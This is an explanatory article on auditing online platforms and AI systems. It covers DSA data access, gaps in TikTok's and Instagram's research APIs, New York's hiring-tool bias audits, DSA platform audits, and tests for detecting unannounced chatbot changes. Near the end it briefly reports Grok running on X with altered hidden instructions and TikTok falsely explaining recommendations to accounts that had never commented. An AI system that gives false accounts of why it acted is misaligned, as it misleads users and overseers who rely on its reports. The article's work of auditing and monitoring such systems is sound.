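If the regulator had given its approval, it would then have sent TikTok a formal request for the data. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, the platform may challenge such a request under Irish law or ask for changes to it, and the two sides may go to mediation. The two sides sign agreements and the platform hands over the data only after any such steps, and the researchers can lose access later if they break the terms.

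In May 2026 the Commission and the national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reported from Weller's talk that regulators had approved no applications by mid-September, nearly eleven months after the portal opened. No approval had been reported by early December. The absence of any approval suggests that the procedure is too hard for ordinary research teams, or that regulators lack the staff to guide them through it.

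Researchers must justify a request for data they have never seen. Weller pointed out that they have to work out what a platform probably records, such as its profiles of users or its flags on suspect posts. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but she described the existing ones as superficial. Researchers who want to compare platforms must also apply separately for each one.

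Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that researchers who obtain platform data will probably have a contract that forbids them to share it outside their team, so journal reviewers could not check the results. They suggest that journals may need a new form of peer review for such work.

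## What Instagram's and TikTok's research interfaces leave out

Researchers who gain access to a platform's data still need to know whether the data match what users see. Most large platforms supply public data to approved researchers through research interfaces that the platforms build and control. Meta's is the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and its other services, and TikTok's is the Research API. A search of either returns only the posts the interface holds, so researchers who rely on it cannot tell what is missing.

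*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) compared Instagram's and TikTok's research interfaces with a record of what the platforms had shown two sock puppet accounts.

### Searching for 4,000 posts

One account browsed Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election. The other browsed TikTok's "For You" feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Both feeds recommend public posts, many by people the user does not follow. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including data that never appeared on the screen. An AI model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, picked out political posts, and the accounts liked them so the platforms would recommend more. The two accounts collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours.

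Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in the research interfaces. This was simple for TikTok because the Research API accepts each video's permanent number. The Meta Content Library replaces Instagram's account and post numbers with new ones, and it cannot look up a post by its web address. The researchers therefore uploaded a list of accounts to see which the library included, then searched for each post by its caption. They checked 114 posts by hand because the caption was missing or identical to another post's.

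They concluded that researchers could get about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok posts.

### Small accounts and vanished posts

Most of the loss on Instagram occurred because, at the time the sock puppet was browsing, the library left out unverified personal accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered this threshold twice. The table shows how much of the sock puppet's feed came from accounts below each threshold.

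| Minimum followers | In force from | Share of posts from smaller accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | April 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

The 49.35% figure is probably too high. Bekavac and Mayer calculated it from follower counts rather than from their searches, and applied the threshold to every account. According to Meta, the threshold covers only personal accounts, and the library includes public business and creator accounts of any size. Many of the people whose posts Instagram recommends to strangers may have creator accounts. The threshold had also dropped to 1,000 before the searches began. Meta still has a stricter rule for downloads, which it allows only for Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers.

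TikTok has no such threshold for its Research API. The API leaves out creators under 18, who supplied 0.64% of the posts in the sock puppet's feed. Far more posts were missing because users had deleted them or made them private, or because TikTok had removed them. By 17 February 2025, 17.7% were gone, and by 4 March, 23.3%. Users could no longer see these videos on TikTok either, but people had already watched them. Between 7% and 10% of the missing videos had been played more than a million times.

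By 4 March, 46% of the political posts had disappeared, compared with 21% of the rest. Bekavac and Palmieri write that posts often vanished because they broke TikTok's rules, but TikTok does not give reasons, so they cannot confirm this. The published percentages imply a sample of about 780 TikTok posts, fewer than 80 of them political. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But all the posts came from one feed, and the AI model's instructions for TikTok included looking for support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, so the result may not hold for political posts in general.

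Neither interface covers live streams or ordinary Stories, the Instagram posts that vanish after 24 hours. New videos can take 48 hours to reach TikTok's API, and posts from new accounts can take four days to reach Meta's library. Bekavac and Mayer write that the library also lacks Stories that users have saved to their profiles as "highlights", but Meta's changelog lists these as added in November 2024. The sock puppets did not record Stories or live streams, so the study cannot show how much of people's viewing the interfaces miss by excluding them.

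### How missing posts bias an estimate

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. Suppose a feed shows a user 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. A month later, half of the harmful posts and a fifth of the others have disappeared. A researcher who collects the data then finds 50 harmful posts and 720 others:

estimated share = 50 / (50 + 720) = 6.5%

The true share was 10%. If harmful and harmless posts had disappeared at the same rate, the estimate would still have been 10%, so the bias comes from the difference between the two rates. Bekavac and Mayer's findings on political posts suggest that such differences can be large. But they did not classify posts as harmful or harmless, so nobody can use their figures to correct an estimate of harm.

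The same bias can create false trends. Posts from January have had longer to disappear than posts from March, so a researcher who collects both in April might conclude that harmful content is increasing when it is not. The researcher also cannot tell whether a platform removed a post after ten minutes or after three weeks and a million views, since the post is missing either way.

Researchers cannot avoid the problem by collecting posts early and keeping them. TikTok requires them to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything the API no longer supplies. Meta sends lists of posts to delete and can suspend researchers who do not comply. Another team that later tries to check a published result will therefore have different data.

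### Missing fields and query limits

Even when the research interfaces include a post, they omit much of the information about it. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields of data, while the library's API supplied 100 and its website showed 14. For TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer cite other researchers' comparison from July 2023, in which the Research API supplied 32 fields and TikTok's website received 186.

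These counts are crude, because one field may hold a view count and another may only control whether the app displays a button. But some of the missing Instagram fields have names such as "integrity_review_decision", "sharing_friction_info" and "gen_ai_detection_method". They seem to record whether Meta had reviewed a post, made it harder to share or checked whether AI had made it, though Bekavac and Mayer had to guess this from the names because Meta does not document the fields. Without them, a researcher can see that few people viewed a post but not whether Instagram had limited its reach. The TikTok count is also out of date. TikTok's *Changelog* lists several fields added since 2023, including video labels and, in May 2026, the number of users who had saved a video as a favourite.

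The interfaces also limit how much researchers can retrieve. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week. Each sock puppet saw 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing a day, so a researcher who looked up every post separately could cover only about four days of one person's viewing a week. Broader searches retrieve more, since one query can return up to 100,000 results. But Meta limits researchers to 500,000 comments a week, and one post in the sample had 3.2 million, which would take more than six weeks to collect.

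TikTok allows 1,000 requests a day, each for up to 100 videos. That would be enough to look up everything that roughly 400 people watch in a day, but another team found that requests for 100 videos did not work reliably.

### Public videos that TikTok's interface did not return

*What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), an early test, reports that the API delivered at most 65% of about 72,000 requested videos. According to TikTok's documentation, the API counts deleted and private videos towards a request but does not return them, which would be an innocent explanation for the shortfall.

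Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, tested whether this explanation was enough. Most of the team worked for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms. They asked the API for information on about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that TikTok users had donated. It returned nothing for 70,239 of them, so the team scraped TikTok to find out which of these were still public.

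| What the team found | Share of the 70,239 videos |
|---|---|
| The API returned the data after further attempts | 18% |
| The video was deleted, private or visible only to friends | 36% |
| The video was public, but was Canadian or an advertisement | about 25% |
| The video was public, and the team could not explain why it was missing | 21% |

The last two rows add up to about one in eight of all the donated videos.

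The first row points to a technical fault in the API, which sometimes left out public videos when the same request included videos that were no longer public. The team could avoid this by requesting videos one at a time, but with 1,000 requests a day they needed about 64 days to work through their list. At that rate, a researcher could look up the videos that four people watch in a day, compared with 400 people when requesting 100 videos at a time.

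TikTok's *Research API Codebook* states that the API excludes Canadian videos but does not explain the other gaps. Almost 10,000 advertisements and 32 of TikTok's own videos were missing. One of TikTok's videos, which had more than 30 million views, showed its chief executive responding to a US bill to ban the app. The team also found 163 accounts that each had at least five videos in the donated data, but the API returned none of those videos. TikTok listed 90 of these accounts as Canadian. Some of the other 73 also belonged to Canadians, so TikTok may decide where an account is based in a way that researchers cannot see.

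In May 2025 the team ran a second test that did not depend on donated data. They took ten videos from each of 339 creators whose work had appeared in TikTok's German feed, excluding Canadian accounts and videos less than three days old. The API returned all ten videos for 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%. Those with none returned included the British newspaper The Sun, which had 30 million followers.

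The two studies differ on why TikTok's data are incomplete. In Bekavac and Mayer's sample, 76.7% of posts were still online in early March and the API supplied about 75%, so most of the missing posts were probably no longer on TikTok. In the donated data, about 10% of videos were no longer public, while 12.5% were public but missing from the API. The donated sample is better evidence of faults in the API because it was hundreds of times larger and came from real users.

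Both teams could find the gaps only because they had their own lists of posts. A researcher who searches the API for every video with a certain hashtag has nothing to compare the results with. Both teams therefore want platforms to let researchers scrape public data as a check. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their audit conflicted with the platforms' terms, which forbid scraping and restrict combining research data with other data.

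Entrena-Serrano and colleagues sent TikTok their report before publishing it, and TikTok agreed to a meeting but had not publicly explained the gaps. In February 2026, TikTok said it had changed its system to cover all public videos, including those it does not allow in the "For You" feed. If the change works, it will help auditors study those excluded videos. Repeating the 2025 tests would show whether it also restored the missing advertisements and accounts.

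### What "publicly accessible" means

The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible", so each platform has chosen its own definition. The main argument for a narrow definition is privacy. Someone with 80 followers may leave her account public without expecting researchers to study her posts. Meta's documentation describes the personal accounts above its threshold as "widely-known individuals and organizations". But prominent accounts in smaller countries may have fewer followers, and Meta said that lowering the threshold to 1,000 made those countries easier to study.

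Bekavac and Palmieri argue that anything a platform recommends to users should count as public, and that platforms should protect privacy through conditions on access instead of leaving posts out. Their argument is persuasive for posts that are still online. Instagram had already shown small accounts' posts to a stranger in Switzerland, where both sock puppets were based, so there seems to be little reason to withhold them from a vetted researcher in a secure system.

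The argument is weaker for posts that users have deleted, because a permanent archive of political opinions that people later regretted could harm them. Platforms could reduce the bias without keeping such an archive by telling researchers how many posts have disappeared and whether the user or the platform removed them. Neither interface currently gives reasons for missing posts.

Bekavac and Mayer go further and count all data sent to a user's device as public, even if the app never displays them. Few people would call a hidden moderation label public, and a platform could avoid sharing such labels by keeping them on its own servers. The DSA's separate route to non-public data seems to suit them better, though it is much slower.

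When the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in October 2025, Meta said its data tools met the law's requirements. TikTok said it had given almost 1,000 research teams access, and that easing its safeguards would put the DSA and the GDPR "in direct tension", according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*. Privacy concerns could justify caution about private individuals, but they do not explain why TikTok's API left out advertisements, a national newspaper and the company's own announcements.

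On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, but they cover only how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. Its wider investigation into Meta continues, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

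## Audits required by law and paid for by the audited company

In most of the earlier cases, the auditors chose their own targets and worked without the company's consent. Two laws require companies to hire auditors. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and Article 37 of the DSA covers the largest online platforms. A hired auditor can ask for records that outsiders never see. But the auditor is paid by the company it judges, which can hire a different firm the next year.

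### What New York's law measures

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023 and was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

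The main measurement, defined in the rule printed with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool that screens résumés passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. US federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such limit. An employer can meet its audit requirement by publishing the ratio of 0.6, but may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

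Auditors must work out the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Some of these groups are very small. In the city's own example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but as a result Indigenous groups are most often missing from published audits.

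Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of all the applicants. This comparison can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of men and 5% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33.

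### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each as if they were looking for a job. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The low numbers don't show that most employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two banks use the same software to score job applicants. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score and the interview equal weight, so it does not. Each bank decides for itself whether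 the law applies and does not have to explain its decision publicly.

An employer that has published nothing may therefore use no such tool, use one in a way the law does not cover, still be waiting for an auditor, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It means that researchers cannot count the employers that don't comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

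It can also be unclear whether the law covers a fully remote job. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says it does if the employer's only office is in New York. If the employer also has offices elsewhere, coverage depends on the facts.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas the penalty for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. This evidence rests on the auditors' recollections, but few other people have seen the unpublished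 results.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published by early November 2024. The city keeps no public list, so they spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the Cornell study than it seems to, because an audit that covers both sexes, seven racial groups and every combination of the two contains 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had the 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8 that the Cornell figures imply, 41% of audits would contain at least one such ratio (1 − 0.977²³ = 0.41).

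A larger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

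In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44%, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and the ratio 0.51. If it selected them all, the rate would be 420/640, or 66%, and the ratio 1.27.

Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest. These figures show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on people whom the auditor could not classify, and are not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

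Some audits used "test data" instead of data from real applicants. The rule allows this when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores don't favour any group, so they can't show whether the tool does.

Most reports used real data, but the rule lets several employers pool theirs, which gives larger samples. Reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted for HireVue's tools seemed to share some results. An applicant to one company cannot tell how much of the pooled data came from that company, which may use the tool quite differently from the others.

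Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because the law binds employers, but most employers rent their tools from vendors, and an employer's auditor usually cannot inspect the vendor's software or training data. Much of the work is therefore arithmetic on a table of past results, similar to Guidehouse's checks of the totals that Meta supplies on housing ads.

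### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

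DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, Hoodline (2026) reported. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of the bias audits. Even with a working helpline, DCWP would have caught few violations, because applicants who never received a notice do not know that software was involved.

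The agency had not sought this job. Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had little basis for saying so, because the 32 companies it reviewed had all published an audit and the most likely violators are among those that had published nothing.

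DCWP's policy may have changed since Sam Levine became commissioner in early 2026. As an FTC official, Levine had rebuked Facebook over its treatment of the NYU researchers. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that Levine's early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

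A bill before the City Council would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how AI tools affect the city's own employees but does not change Local Law 144.

### The yearly audits under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The auditor checks whether the platform meets each of its duties under the DSA, such as assessing systemic risks and protecting minors, and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and must publish the report. The European Commission also receives a copy and may investigate further.

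The platform chooses the auditor, but the firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for the next 12. The firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

The Commission's detailed rules require "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. They give less detail on how to reach it. Evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and the auditor judges what that means for a recommender system.

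*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed an international standard, ISAE 3000, and used methods that come from financial auditing. With these methods, auditors read documents and samples of code, question managers, watch staff carry out a procedure, repeat it themselves, or seek confirmation from third parties.

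The table shows how the firms checked three rules that depend on what an algorithm does.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform chooses their recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
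| No ads based on profiles of minors | Said YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating it |
| No ads based on profiles of sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that contracts make advertisers responsible for the data they use | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

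On the first rule, the check at Meta could confirm that a switch existed but not that it had any effect. EY's check at YouTube was better because the auditors looked at the recommendations themselves, though they did not report how much the recommendations changed. KPMG tried to answer a harder question, whether the options had worked throughout the year, and wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made".

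KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while other auditors gave YouTube and Meta positive ones on thinner evidence. The opinions may differ mainly because the auditors required different amounts of proof, so comparing the opinions alone would make TikTok's controls look worse. The difference also gives platforms a reason to prefer a less demanding auditor.

The three checks on sensitive data have a different weakness. They concern what an advertiser can ask for or is responsible for. The experiments with job and housing ads showed that Facebook's delivery software could produce a racially skewed audience that the advertiser had never requested, and removing an option from the advertiser's menu does not rule that out.

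Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may contain the accuracy figures missing for YouTube, and auditors may have done more than they described. But researchers and users have only the public versions, and they cannot judge from those whether a positive opinion is justified.

### Testing behaviour instead

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural tests with sock puppets. Their example tests compliance with the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling. Two sets of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, would have the same mix of interests and browse for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would then count the ads that matched each account's interests. If minors did not see significantly fewer of these than adults, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

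Such a test would observe what the platform does, and an auditor could repeat it all year. But the proposed rule for interpreting the result is faulty, because whether a platform passes can depend on the size of the test. If minors see 20 matching ads and adults see 30, the difference is not statistically significant, so the platform fails. If a test ten times as large finds 200 and 300, the difference is significant and the platform passes, although minors saw the same proportion of matching ads in both tests. The ban also applies to every minor, so showing them fewer profiled ads than adults is not enough. A better test would compare each minor's ads with those shown to minors who have other interests, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* did on TikTok.

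The behavioural test in that study found creators' promotions that TikTok showed to minors. An audit of the written rule would have missed them, because the rule does not cover such promotions.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge the known weaknesses of sock puppets and that each platform needs its own software. Auditors cannot use sock puppets to check whether a company has enough moderators or keeps its data secure. Solarova and colleagues therefore want sock-puppet tests to supplement the existing audits.

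The two methods would also correct each other. An auditor inside the company relies heavily on the company's explanations, which can be wrong. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", but those accounts had never commented on anything.

### The 2026 reports

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the reports available on 1 December, when some platforms had not yet published theirs. The clearest conflict between a platform and its auditor was at Pornhub, which again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second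 year in a row.

So an auditor paid by a platform can still find against it. But this case was unusually easy to judge, because anyone can see whether a site checks ages. An auditor needs much more skill and evidence to find fault with a ranking model. The repeated finding also shows that a negative opinion has little force by itself. Pornhub kept its policy for another year, and only the Commission can impose a fine.

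Most companies now measure their protection of children against guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which they did not do in the previous round. Auditors can therefore judge platforms against the same text instead of inventing their own tests, as EY did when it accepted a user's stated age as sufficient. But the guidelines do not include a method for measuring a platform's behaviour, and the reports are mostly companies' own accounts of their risks and safeguards, with an auditor's comments.

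### Whether the audits do more good than harm

Critics of mandatory audits warn of "audit washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make a harmful system look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, which used only test data, displayed every result in green, meaning "clear". On this view, a weak audit can be worse than none because applicants and regulators may stop looking for problems.

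Defenders of these audits usually reply that auditing takes time to mature. The United States began to require audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s, and accountants spent decades agreeing on standards and training people to apply them. Algorithm audits under Local Law 144 and the DSA are about three years old. A regulator that waited for perfect methods would never start, and auditors learn by doing the work.

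The history of finance supports only part of that reply. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Accounting standards were very detailed by then, but experience had not removed the conflict of interest. So the next year Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

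New York's experience also suggests that a precise standard is not enough. The city's impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it can never exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Often the auditors had disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate, for example when a group was very small. Such differences come to light only if someone checks the auditors' work, and in New York academics and civil liberties researchers did so.

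The DSA audits deserve more time to improve than the Local Law 144 audits, because the duties are broader, the auditors have a legal right to inspect the company, and the published reports are detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. KPMG's admission about TikTok was useful because it identified evidence that platforms should keep, such as a dated record of changes to the recommender system. Local Law 144 has more basic faults that practice will not fix. The public cannot tell which employers are covered, and audits can go unpublished.

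A New York audit can support a claim about selection rates among applicants whose race and sex are known, and most of the DSA checks described above support claims about whether a control exists. Neither kind of audit justifies calling a system safe or fair. Companies would find their audits harder to use as advertising if they had to describe them only in terms of the claims they support.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

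Both laws try to keep auditors independent by banning certain ties. New York excludes auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The DSA also limits consulting, fees and years of service. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts but leave the main one, which is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client. Solarova and colleagues say that too little attention has gone to rotating audit firms, state-funded audit bodies and adversarial audits, in which the auditor sets out to find faults.

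The smallest change is to make platforms switch audit firms more often, for example every three years instead of every ten. Each firm would then have less future income at stake, and a new firm might notice what the old one had missed. But the platform would still choose the next firm, and each new firm would have to learn a very complicated system from the beginning.

A state body would not depend on the platform's fees, but it would need a budget and specialist staff, and DCWP's record gives reason to worry about both. A government might also pressure its own auditors, particularly over how a platform treats political speech. A levy on platforms could fund the body without giving them a say in the results.

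Outside researchers have the strongest incentive to look for faults, and platforms cannot replace them with more agreeable auditors. They could also check official audits by repeating key tests. However, they cannot see internal records, and like earlier auditors, they still face bans, legal threats and incomplete data. They may also be biased towards finding serious harm, because it attracts more attention than a clean result.

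Another option is to keep private auditors but not let the company choose them. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution in which third-party auditors reported false data. In one such study, an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully than those chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

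This experiment is better evidence than exists for the other proposals, though it comes from a different field. It changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It is also easier to repeat a measurement on a chimney than on a feed, which may have changed by the following week. A second auditor would need the first one's saved data, the settings of its test accounts and a record of what the platform had changed in between.

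Gerchick and colleagues recommend a simpler reform that would help no matter who pays for the audit. Employers would have to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. Employers could then no longer withhold audits whose results they disliked.

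## Monitoring chatbots that change without notice

Anyone can question a chatbot, but an auditor sees only the answers to their own questions because other people's conversations are private. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, usually only the teenager and the company have a record of it, so outsiders never see most of the harm users experience.

An auditor must also decide which version of a chatbot to test, because companies offer many chatbots both as an app and through an API. The app usually adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and may choose among several models or filter out some answers. The API gives developers a model with fewer of these additions. Running thousands of tests is far easier through the API, but the API may not behave like the app that most people use.

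*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who tested Grok only through xAI's API would probably have missed all three.

### Whether GPT-4 got worse

In the spring of 2023 many users became convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse, and OpenAI denied degrading it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the model's March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In one test they asked both versions whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

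GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers appeared to collapse between its March and June versions, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. In most cases neither did the arithmetic. The March version would list the possible divisors and then give an answer without dividing by any of them. Most of the apparent collapse came from a change in the model's default guess.

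Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. In this revised test, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance, while the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The two teams had chosen different composite numbers, which could explain why the 84.0% seems to contradict the critics. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than four-fifths of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30. A model that recognized only multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and called everything else prime would score about 91% on Chen and colleagues' revised test and 50% on the critics' test. So the March version of GPT-4 could have scored 84.0% without being able to test whether a number is prime.

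The revised study has better evidence of a different change, in how GPT-4 responded when asked to think step by step. The March version's responses averaged 638 characters, and the June version's averaged four, which is little more than the answer. Asking for the steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June.

The critics distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gains its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then adjust its behaviour with fine-tuning, a cheaper form of training that they repeat often. The June version may have kept an ability that the old prompt no longer brought out. In a programming test, for example, it added text around its code that stopped the output from running. The researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

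The critics were right that the study did not show a loss of ability. But they also accepted that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way, because a product built around the old behaviour may stop working.

### Comparing a service with the original model

OpenAI had labelled the two versions of GPT-4 by date, so Chen and colleagues knew that they were different models. Unannounced changes are harder to detect because chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the same model may give two different answers to the same question.

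*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a statistical test for detecting unannounced changes to a model. The test works best for models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies run Llama for customers who lack the computers to run it themselves, and a company can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which is called quantization.

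The auditor sends the same prompts to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. The test then measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. It combines three averages:

distance = similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

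Suppose two answers from the copy match at 30% of positions on average, two answers from the service at 35%, and one answer from each at 31%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.35 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.03. If the service and the copy were the same model, one answer from each would be as similar as two answers from either, and the distance would be close to zero.

To test whether 0.03 could be due to chance, the auditor can run a permutation test, repeatedly pooling the two sets of answers, splitting them at random into two new sets, and measuring the distance again. If only four of 1,000 random splits produce a distance of 0.03 or more, chance is a poor explanation. When the auditor can easily get more answers from the trusted copy, comparing the copy with itself many times serves the same purpose and can detect smaller differences.

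In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one company's offering of one model. Eleven of them, including all of Perplexity's, differed from the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was. Each test cost less than $1.

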